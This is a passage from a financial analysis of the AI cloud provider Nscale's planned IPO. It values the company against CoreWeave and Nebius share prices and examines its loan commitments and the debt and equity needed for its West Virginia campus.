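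The companies also chose when to sell. Those that expected a poor reception may have stayed private, as Lambda and Crusoe have so far, and the public may never learn of a US listing plan that was abandoned while the draft filing was still confidential. The known cases are therefore probably more favourable than the full set of attempts. Failed sales are also the least informative, because banks do not publish the orders they received and buyers and sellers never agreed on a price.

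Comparing Firmus with itself over its last week avoids some of these problems. Its data centres, accounts and signed contracts were presumably much the same on Thursday as when it had set its price the week before, yet the price under discussion had fallen by a quarter. The market, the CDC news or the first real orders could have caused the fall, and all three came within the same few days.

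## What the prices of listed AI cloud providers imply

Nscale has no share price. Its most comparable listed rivals are CoreWeave and Nebius, an Amsterdam company. Both lost about half their value in the month after 6 October, so a valuation of Nscale based on these rivals would have been much lower in November than in September, when Nscale filed.

### The fall in CoreWeave and Nebius

| Date (2026) | CoreWeave | Nebius |
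|---|---|---|
| 30 September | About $90 | – |
| 6 October | $91.60 | $250 |
| 29 October | $60.80 | – |
| 5 November | $43.70 | – |
| 6 November, during trading | $45.89 | $130.78 |
| Early December | About $48 | – |

The 6 November prices come from *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026), and most of the earlier ones are calculated from the percentage changes given there. The September figure is an estimate based on trend.at's report that CoreWeave lost more than 40% in October (*CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich*, 2026). For December, *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026) put the shares 16% below a recent high of $56.93, or at about $48. That was 65% below CoreWeave's 52-week high of $138.25 but still above its IPO price of $40.

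Investors were already worried about CoreWeave's debt in mid-October. On 22 October, Nebius shares fell 6% even though the company announced a new credit line from Citi (Moadel, 2026, *Nebius Declines 6% Despite Fresh Citi Financing*). On 30 October, CoreWeave fell 11% and Nebius 9% after Microsoft and Alphabet gave surprising signals about their spending (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*). Large technology companies rent much of the capacity that AI cloud providers build, so a cut in their budgets would hurt the providers' future contracts.

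The next large fall came on 5 November, after the US midterm elections. Thoelcke quotes the Bloomberg editor Eric Weiner as saying that newly elected governors in Texas and Ohio would try to block companies that had planned to build there. One of Nscale's sites is in Ward County, Texas, so this concern applies to Nscale too.

On 10 November, CoreWeave reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and raised its forecast for 2026 to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its shares rose more than 5% in late trading. But CoreWeave also lost $709 million, and its interest bill of $846 million was four times its operating income.

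Two days later, Nebius reported revenue of $981 million, up 571% from a year earlier. Its net loss was only $37.5 million, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). Thoelcke had calculated that Nebius needed about $2 billion of revenue in the second half of the year to meet its guidance, and third-quarter revenue was nearly half of that. However, Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that data centre construction was running late. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2027 at $40 billion to $45 billion, at least ten times the company's annualised revenue.

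Investors kept selling shares in AI cloud providers despite good results. On 4 December, CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Nebius 11.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. The cause was a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

That news is less directly relevant to Nscale because OpenAI, a large CoreWeave customer, withdrew from its planned Nscale sites in April. Nscale's largest contract is with Anthropic, whose newly listed shares rose 4.1% that day. Slower growth at OpenAI could still hurt Nscale indirectly, because any capacity OpenAI gave up would compete with Nscale's for other customers.

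### Sector doubts or a falling market?

The US market was weak in these weeks, especially technology shares. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. On 25 November, the narrower Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its record close, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026). Investors worried about returns on AI spending, new tariffs, inflation and higher interest rates.

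The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December, about 12% below its record. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. CoreWeave's shares fell about 47% between the end of September and early December.

At first sight, the general fall in technology shares explains about a quarter of the fall in CoreWeave's share price, and the fall in chip shares explains about half. The rest would then be due to doubts about AI cloud providers in particular.

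The fall in CoreWeave's share price from $90 to $48 overstates investors' doubts, however, because the company has so much debt. Its third-quarter loss of $709 million came to $1.27 a share, which implies about 558 million shares. Those shares were worth about $50 billion at $90 each and about $27 billion at $48. With the $46.9 billion CoreWeave owed at the end of September added to both figures, the value of the whole business fell from $97 billion to $74 billion, or 24%, almost exactly as much as chip shares fell.

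CoreWeave's debt affects its shareholders as a mortgage affects a homeowner. If a house worth $500,000 has a $400,000 mortgage, a 10% fall in its price halves the owner's stake. CoreWeave's shareholders bear almost all of any fall in the value of the business, at least until lenders begin to doubt that the company can repay them.

Some lenders had such doubts. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that yields on some CoreWeave bonds had topped 16%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so CoreWeave's debt was probably worth less than the $46.9 billion it owed, which would mean the business had lost more than 24% of its value.

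The fall in Nebius's shares is also hard to explain by debt alone. Thoelcke thought Nebius, with $8 billion in cash, was much safer than CoreWeave, yet its shares fell almost as far. They may have been priced more optimistically beforehand, but the similar falls suggest that investors had turned against AI cloud providers as a group.

There are signs of this on individual days too. On 27 November, CoreWeave rose nearly 8% before the market opened, along with chipmakers, then fell more than 2% below its previous close. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Reverse Earlier Advance, Fall More Than 2%* (2026) attributed the reversal to concern about AI cloud providers. On 4 December, CoreWeave and Nebius fell by 11% to 12%, while the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia each fell by about 8%. The Nasdaq fell by 2.4% and the Dow Jones index of large established companies by 0.8%. 24/7 Wall St. took the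 gap between the two indices as a sign that investors were moving money out of AI shares but not out of shares altogether.

Chip shares are an imperfect benchmark because Nvidia had its own problems. Jensen Huang left as chief executive on 12 November and was back by the week of 23 November. On 4 December, Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly report, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Without these problems, chip shares might have fallen less, in which case doubts about AI cloud providers would explain more of CoreWeave's fall.

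If Nscale's reported September target of $35 billion had fallen by the same 47% as CoreWeave's shares, it would have been about $18.7 billion by early December, close to the top of the range that investors suggested in October. If it had fallen by only 24%, like the value of CoreWeave's whole business, it would have been about $26.6 billion. The higher figure is probably the better guide because Nscale has much less debt relative to its size.

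### How valuation by comparison works

Investors often value a company without a share price by looking at similar companies that have one. The method has four steps:

1. Choose one or more listed companies with a similar business and similar risks.
2. Work out each one's enterprise value, which is the value of its shares plus its debt minus its cash.
3. Divide the enterprise value by some measure of the business, such as revenue.
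4. Multiply the result by the same measure for the unlisted company, then subtract its debt and add its cash to get the value of its shares.

Enterprise value lets investors compare companies that have borrowed different amounts. Two companies may own identical data centres, but if one borrowed $40 billion to build them and the other borrowed nothing, their shares will have very different values. Someone who bought either company outright would also take on its debts and receive its cash.

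CoreWeave is the main comparison below because it is the largest listed AI cloud provider and has long contracts like Nscale's. Relying on one company is risky, since its ratios may reflect problems that Nscale does not share. Nebius is growing faster and loses much less money than CoreWeave, so Nebius's ratios would probably be higher.

At $48 a share, CoreWeave's shares and debt come to about $73.7 billion. This total is before subtracting CoreWeave's cash, so it and the values it implies for Nscale are somewhat too high. Each $5 billion of cash would lower CoreWeave's ratios by about 7%.

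*CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports the other inputs: CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue, more than 1.7 gigawatts of power running, and third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion at an annual rate.

Nscale's revenue in the same quarter was about $668 million at an annual rate, and its contracts came to $105.8 billion in November. Its running power has to be estimated. Nscale had deployed 5.4% of its chips by September, and 5.4% of its 1.37 gigawatts is 74 megawatts. The planned power per chip at Loughton suggests about 54 megawatts. The calculations below use the higher figure, which favours Nscale.

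Valuations of $30 billion and $16 billion put Nscale's shares at 107 and 57 times first-half revenue. Including its net debt of $1.9 billion raises those multiples to 114 and 64.

The adjustment is small for Nscale and very large for CoreWeave:

| Measure | CoreWeave | Nscale at $30 billion | Nscale at $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share value ÷ annualised third-quarter revenue | 1.8 | 45 | 24 |
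| Enterprise value ÷ annualised third-quarter revenue | 5.0 | 48 | 27 |
| Share value ÷ contracted revenue | 20% | 28% | 15% |
| Enterprise value ÷ contracted revenue | 56% | 30% | 17% |
| Share value per running megawatt | $16 million | $405 million | $216 million |
| Enterprise value per running megawatt | $43 million | $431 million | $242 million |

In the two contract rows, Nscale at $30 billion looks more expensive than CoreWeave on share value alone, but only about half as expensive once debt is included. Relative to revenue and running power, Nscale is far more expensive at either valuation.

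### Three prices for Nscale

The final step is to apply CoreWeave's enterprise-value ratios to Nscale and subtract Nscale's net debt of $1.9 billion:

| Measure | Implied enterprise value | Implied value of Nscale's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised third-quarter revenue | $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Running power | $3.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Contracted revenue | $58.8 billion | $56.9 billion |

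The highest estimate is more than 40 times the lowest. Based on first-half rather than third-quarter revenue, Nscale's implied enterprise value would be $1.4 billion. That is less than its net debt, so its shares would be worth nothing.

These values describe Nscale at the end of September, before its convertible notes become shares. If its debt figure includes the $2.36 billion of notes, their conversion would turn Nscale's net debt into net cash of about $0.4 billion. Its total equity value would then be about $2.4 billion higher in every row, but noteholders would own part of that equity. The low values would rise by a large percentage but stay far below any valuation reported in the press.

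None of the three valuations is a sensible price for Nscale. The two low ones include no value for contracts it has not started to serve, and the high one values unbuilt data centres the same as existing ones.

### Why contracts flatter an unbuilt company

CoreWeave had about 37% of its contracted power running at the end of September, compared with about 5% for Nscale. To reach 37%, Nscale would need roughly 430 more megawatts running, slightly less than the 460 megawatts of its first building for Anthropic. That building will cost at least $30 billion.

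The value based on contracts can be corrected, roughly, by subtracting that cost:

$56.9 billion − $30 billion = about $27 billion

This is near the valuation Nscale reportedly wanted in October, which suggests the target was not absurd if investors trust Nscale's contracts as much as CoreWeave's. But the $30 billion is a minimum, and the calculation ignores the interest Nscale would pay during construction.

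The implied valuation also depends heavily on the date. With CoreWeave's shares at $90, the same method would have valued Nscale at about $46 billion. A target of $35 billion would have looked cautious in September and much too high by December, without any change in Nscale's business.

Contracted capacity can be slow to come into operation. In the third quarter, CoreWeave added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of operating power. Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and capital spending but kept its year-end target for operating power at just over 1.85 gigawatts. The better forecast came from higher prices and a different mix of contracts, not faster construction.

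### Why current revenue may understate Nscale

A newly finished building earns nothing until its customer accepts it, and it may then bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Valuing the company on last quarter's revenue therefore gives no value to a building that is about to open, even though nearly all the money for it has been spent.

Some of this growth has already begun, since the contracts active by 12 November would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. Applying CoreWeave's ratio of five times revenue to that amount would value Nscale's shares at about $3.7 billion, well over twice the figure based on its third quarter.

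The Anthropic building would add about $7.4 billion of revenue a year. At five times revenue, it would be worth about $37 billion once open, at most $7 billion more than its cost. Adding that $7 billion to the $3.7 billion gives about $11 billion for Nscale's shares, much less than the $27 billion from the corrected contract measure. The lower figure excludes both the value of the contracts behind Nscale's other unfinished sites and the cost of finishing those sites.

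The $7 billion gain could disappear once the two-year wait is taken into account. An investor who wanted a return of 15% a year would pay only about $28 billion today for a building worth $37 billion in two years, which is less than it would cost to build. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yield more than 15%. This comparison slightly understates Nscale's profit, because the company would spend some of the construction money later, but the profit is still small enough to vanish if the building opens late or costs much more than planned.

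The case for a higher value rests partly on rental prices. CoreWeave's managers said they had raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older chips were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. If these higher prices last, Nscale could replace a departing customer on better terms and keep earning money from its chips after their first contracts end. It would gain little from the contracts it has already signed, because their prices are largely agreed in advance. Global Data Center Hub warns that prices driven up by scarcity will fall when supply catches up.

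Valuing companies by their running power avoids some of the problems with using revenue, because a site counts as soon as it is working. But revenue per megawatt varies widely with the chips installed and the prices customers pay. CoreWeave earns about $8.6 million a year from each running megawatt, whereas the Anthropic contract would bring Nscale about $16 million. A comparison based on power would therefore value the new building almost 50% lower than one based on revenue.

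All three measures also leave out the 10 gigawatts of potential power that Nscale claims. Some of the sites behind that figure may be valuable even if Nscale never builds on them. CoreWeave's ratios reflect the value of its own undeveloped sites, but there is little reason to think it has as many as Nscale relative to its size.

### What CoreWeave's price cannot tell investors

CoreWeave's share price is good evidence of how much investors currently discount for the risks it shares with Nscale. Both companies borrow heavily to buy chips that will lose value, depend on a few large customers and can lose money when construction runs late. If investors can buy CoreWeave at five times its revenue, they need a specific reason to pay 48 times revenue for Nscale.

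Nscale's contracts might be that reason, but only if it can fulfil them, and investors can't judge that from CoreWeave's price. Nscale hopes to deliver 2 gigawatts in West Virginia by mid-2028, which is more than CoreWeave has running at all its sites today. At its third-quarter pace, CoreWeave would need ten quarters to add that much, while Nscale has about six.

The price depends heavily on Nscale's chance of success. Suppose its shares are worth $27 billion if it builds as reliably as CoreWeave, and nothing if it fails. Investors would pay about $19 billion if they gave it a 70% chance of success, and about $16 billion at 60%. These figures happen to match the two ends of the range reported in October, but investors named that range when CoreWeave's shares were at a different price, and nobody has reported how they arrived at it. With the $11 billion figure, the same calculation gives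 less than $8 billion even at 70%.

CoreWeave's share price already includes some risk of failure. The company faces a class action alleging that it hid construction delays, and Dina quotes an analyst who calls it "a structurally challenged business". The percentages above therefore measure how much less likely Nscale is to deliver than CoreWeave, not its overall chance of success. Investors would have to look at Nscale's own record and financing to estimate its overall chance.

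## What lenders have committed and what remains unfunded

Between February and August 2026, lenders committed about $6.1 billion in loans to Nscale. The company can spend most of that only at sites other than Monarch, the West Virginia campus for which it must raise at least $30 billion to serve Anthropic. A $3 billion IPO would cover little of that amount, but it could help Nscale borrow much more, because lenders usually want a borrower to put in some of its own money before they release theirs.

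### Why an AI cloud provider borrows so much

An AI cloud provider has to pay for chips and buildings before a site earns anything, and one site can cost more than the company is worth. If Nscale raised all $30 billion for Monarch by selling new shares at a pre-money valuation of $30 billion, the new shareholders would own half the company. At a valuation of $16 billion, they would own 65%.

Debt can also raise the owners' return. If a $1 billion site earns 12% a year before interest, owners who paid the full cost themselves make 12%. If they borrow $800 million of it at 8%, they pay $64 million a year in interest and keep $56 million, which is 28% of the $200 million they put in. But if the site earns only 6%, the interest exceeds the earnings and they lose money.

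Providers often borrow for one site or group of sites at a time. The provider signs a customer, then places the chips and the customer's contract in a separate subsidiary, which borrows the money. Nscale's borrower in Texas, for example, is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. The parent pays part of the cost and the lenders promise the rest, often as a delayed-draw loan. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* explains that such a loan lets Nscale take the money in stages as it deploys hardware, so it does not pay full interest on chips that have yet to arrive. Once the site opens, the customer's payments usually go to the lenders first, and the parent gets what is left.

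If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can seize the chips, but chips lose value quickly. Suppose $1 billion of chips lose 30% of their value each year, and the borrower repays its loan in five equal yearly instalments. With an $800 million loan, the borrower owes $640 million after the first year and the chips are worth $700 million, so selling them would repay the lenders. With a $900 million loan, it would owe $720 million and the lenders would be $20 million short. This is one reason lenders insist that the borrower pay a share of the cost.

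Lenders also examine closely who will pay to use the chips. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) writes that shorter hardware lifecycles are leading chip lenders to rely less on the equipment alone and more on contracted revenue, utilisation and how risks are divided.

An IPO would probably widen Nscale's access to debt. Nscale doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling shares, so it can use that money as its own contribution to the cost of a site. If lenders provide 80% of the cost, each dollar from Nscale brings in four dollars of loans. The IPO would also turn the convertible notes from the pre-IPO round into shares, leaving the parent with less debt. A listed company can also sell more shares fairly quickly if a project runs over budget, which reassures lenders, at least while its share price holds up.

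### The loans so far

| Date (2026) | Committed | Lenders or arrangers | Security | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $1.4 billion | PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, with other funds and banks | Chips | Chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain |
| May | $790 million | ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin | Senior secured on the project | A 108-megawatt data centre at Narvik, Norway |
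| July | $900 million | Twelve banks | Not announced | General liquidity |
| August | Up to $1.85 billion | Arranged by J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs | Senior secured | Chips and equipment in Ward County, Texas |
| August | Up to $1.2 billion | Arranged by J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs | Senior secured | Chips and refitting in Madison, North Carolina |

The terms come from Nscale's announcements of the February loan (Nscale, 2026), the July credit facility (Nscale, 2026) and the two August loans, and from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). The three announcements give no interest rates. Nscale did not disclose the price, length or conditions of the Narvik loan, according to The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026).

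The five commitments total $6.14 billion. The Narvik lenders may provide another $790 million for a 115-megawatt expansion, but they have not committed to do so.

Lenders normally release committed money in instalments, and only if the borrower meets certain conditions, such as having a customer contract in force. At the end of June, Nscale had borrowed very little, although lenders had committed $2.19 billion. If the $5.5 billion it owed three months later includes the convertible notes, its other debt was about $3.2 billion, or roughly half of the loan commitments. Nscale would then have about $3 billion left to draw, most of it for particular sites. The main exception is the July facility, a revolving credit line that Nscale can draw, repay and draw again for general purposes.

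The loans also cover very different shares of each site's cost. The Madison loan provides $30 million per megawatt of capacity, while the Ward County loan provides less than $7 million per megawatt for 275 megawatts. At Madison's rate, Ward County would need more than $8 billion. The rest will have to come from further loans, Nscale's own funds or the customer.

Part of the Texas plan is also less certain than its headline capacity suggests. Ionic, which supplies power there, has agreed to provide another 89 megawatts if it becomes available, but it needs regulatory approval and owes no penalty if it can't deliver, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that Microsoft had decided not to use an option to rent more capacity at a Texas data centre. The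 decision doesn't affect the contracts Microsoft has already signed, but Nscale can't borrow against the declined option.

Some of these lenders have reasons to lend besides the loan itself. According to Rijo's list, at least six of the twelve banks in the July facility are also working on the IPO, including Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley. Banks often lend to a company to win its more profitable business. If the twelve shared the facility equally, each risked only $75 million. Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, called the facility a sign of "real institutional confidence", but the banks also had fees to gain. Eksfin is Norway's state export-finance agency, so it has policy aims as well as commercial ones.

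The February loan is better evidence of ordinary demand from lenders. Nscale described it as oversubscribed, and Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) lists two more investors, Stonepeak and Neuberger. Blue Owl had bought equity in Nscale the previous October, but PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, has no reported stake.

Both August loans received investment-grade ratings, meaning a rating agency thought default unlikely. Nscale, which lost more than a billion dollars in six months, would struggle to get such a rating on its own. Agencies can rate a loan to a subsidiary more highly if a strong customer has promised to pay the rent, and Microsoft is Nscale's customer in Texas. The ratings are therefore good evidence about the two loans but not about Nscale as a whole.

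### How much equity Monarch would need

The $30 billion is for a single data centre at Monarch, to be financed with debt and equity. That is about $65 million for each of the 460 megawatts Anthropic has agreed to rent. Nscale hopes to deliver up to 2 gigawatts at the campus by the first half of 2028. The Next Web cites planning documents that put the cost of the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips.

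Nobody has reported what share of the cost lenders would cover. The table shows three possibilities.

| Debt share | Debt for the first building | Equity for the first building | Part of that equity a $3 billion IPO would cover | Equity for the $71 billion campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $21 billion | $9 billion | One-third | $21.3 billion |
| 80% | $24 billion | $6 billion | Half | $14.2 billion |
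| 90% | $27 billion | $3 billion | All | $7.1 billion |

If debt covered 80% of the cost of the whole campus, the equity needed for the rest would almost equal investors' March valuation of Nscale.

The equity for the first building looks more manageable. Lenders to a subsidiary often count money from the parent as equity even if the parent borrowed it, so the convertible note proceeds could help. Nscale's September cash, Nvidia's last $1 billion and a $3 billion IPO add up to about $7.6 billion, enough to cover the middle row. But Nscale also has to cover its operating losses and pay its share of the other sites.

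Finding the debt is harder. With 80% debt financing, Nscale would need to borrow almost four times as much for one building as lenders have committed to all its other projects, and 13 times its largest loan so far. Lenders will sometimes commit very large sums to a small provider. Firmus, the Australian company that withdrew its IPO, has a $10 billion facility led by Blackstone, but Nscale would need more than twice that amount.

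### What lenders were charging in the autumn

CoreWeave is the best guide to the cost of debt for AI cloud providers, although it is much larger than Nscale. Its third-quarter interest bill of $846 million, on debt of $46.9 billion, implies an average annual rate of about 7.2%. The actual rate was probably a little higher if CoreWeave borrowed more during the quarter.

New unsecured borrowing would have cost far more, judging by the yields above 16% on some of CoreWeave's bonds before its November results. CoreWeave does not pay that rate on the existing bonds, whose yields rise when their prices fall. For example, a five-year bond that pays 9% a year yields 16% if its price falls to 77 cents on the dollar. But investors are unlikely to accept much less than 16% on a new bond with similar risks, which probably helps explain why CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being.

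Banks were still lending to the sector. Nebius, for example, got its credit line from Citi during the sell-off. Private lenders seldom publish their margins, so it is hard to say how much more expensive secured loans like Nscale's had become.

The interest rate matters a great deal at Monarch. The next table shows the yearly payments, including interest, needed to repay the debt for the first building over Anthropic's six-year contract. It leaves out interest during construction and any value the chips have after the contract ends.

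| Debt share | At 8% | At 12% | At 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $4.5 billion | $5.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 80% | $5.2 billion | $5.8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 90% | $5.8 billion | $6.6 billion | $7.3 billion |

Anthropic would pay Nscale about $7.4 billion a year. With 80% debt at 8%, Nscale would have about $2.2 billion a year left for power, staff, repairs and profit. With 90% debt at 16%, it would have almost nothing left, so no sensible lender would agree to those terms.

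A higher interest rate also increases the equity Nscale needs, so a bad bond market could damage the Monarch plan more than a low IPO price would. Suppose lenders want Anthropic's yearly payments to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. At 8%, Nscale could borrow up to $26.4 billion and would need $3.6 billion of equity. At 16%, it could borrow only $21.1 billion and would need $8.9 billion of equity.

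The Bank of England warned about this kind of borrowing in its Financial Stability Report in late November (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

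The warning is about the financial system as a whole, but Nscale's finances fit the description well. Nvidia sells it chips, holds its notes and supports some of its leases, and several banks are both lending to it and preparing to sell its shares. Nscale also competes for money with those large cloud companies, whose bonds are much safer. A $24 billion loan for Monarch would equal about 8% of all the debt those companies were expected to issue in the year.

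### Does the delay endanger the Anthropic contract?

On the pessimistic view, Nscale has lost its main source of equity just when it needs to start spending. Anthropic can leave if Nscale fails to raise the money or finish on time. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Monarch is due to come online in 2027, which leaves little slack for an IPO in March.

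The missing $3 billion could also delay loans. If lenders cover 80% of the cost and want Nscale to pay its share first or alongside them, the shortfall would hold up $12 billion of lending. Half the money for the building would then depend on the IPO.

On an optimistic view, Nscale can raise the equity elsewhere, because its pre-IPO round was larger than the planned IPO. But investors in that round were counting on a listing.

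Customers could pay in advance. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in. *What the Price Believes* (Collins, 2026) counts $19.2 billion of customer cash still to come for Nscale. This probably refers to advance payments, because it is far below the contract total. It is unclear how much could go towards Monarch, though Microsoft's advances would presumably go towards Microsoft's sites.

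Anthropic has a reason to help if it needs the computing power. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and $6 billion of equity for the first building is only about 0.6% of that valuation. But Anthropic has also signed deals worth $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, so it has alternatives and can bargain hard over any rescue.

Another customer might take Anthropic's place. Capelouto's source said that Google and Microsoft were both in talks for the capacity that went to Anthropic, but Stanciuc writes that both companies passed on it. Lenders can be more confident of finding a replacement if both still wanted the capacity when Nscale chose Anthropic. Nvidia could also lend more or guarantee part of the debt, but it would take on more of the risk that Nscale, its own customer, fails.

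If the listing is delayed until March, the optimistic view seems more likely to be right. Nscale had more cash in September than it hoped to raise in the IPO, so it can begin work and place some orders. The optimistic view would be much harder to defend if the listing slipped to late 2027, or if lenders refused to commit to Monarch until Nscale was public. Spending on early work could then leave Nscale with an unfinished building and less cash for its other projects.

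### What lenders reveal that shareholders do not

A lender who charges 8% earns no more than that even if Nscale becomes ten times larger, so the lender cares mostly about whether Nscale can repay. A shareholder may accept a large risk of failure for a small chance of an enormous gain. This is why Nscale could get investment-grade ratings in August and then meet resistance to a $30 billion valuation in October. The August lenders were relying on two sites and their contracts, while buyers of the shares had to believe in nearly everything Nscale plans to build.

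Collins values Nscale's contracted business at $16 billion if the company delivers it, and argues that every higher reported price rests on the assumption that Monarch will find customers and financing. If he is right, most of the gap between $16 billion and $30 billion depends on loans that no lender has yet agreed to make.

The lack of a Monarch loan is only weak evidence that lenders have refused. Anthropic signed in August, and a loan of more than $20 billion can take many months to arrange. Nscale's existing loans are also weak evidence of what lenders would accept now, because they all predate the autumn sell-off. Investors would learn much more from a new Monarch loan, particularly if Nscale disclosed the debt share and the interest rate. A lender willing to cover 90% of the cost at 8% would have to be fairly sure that the building will open on time, while one offering 70% at 12% would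 leave much more of that risk to shareholders.
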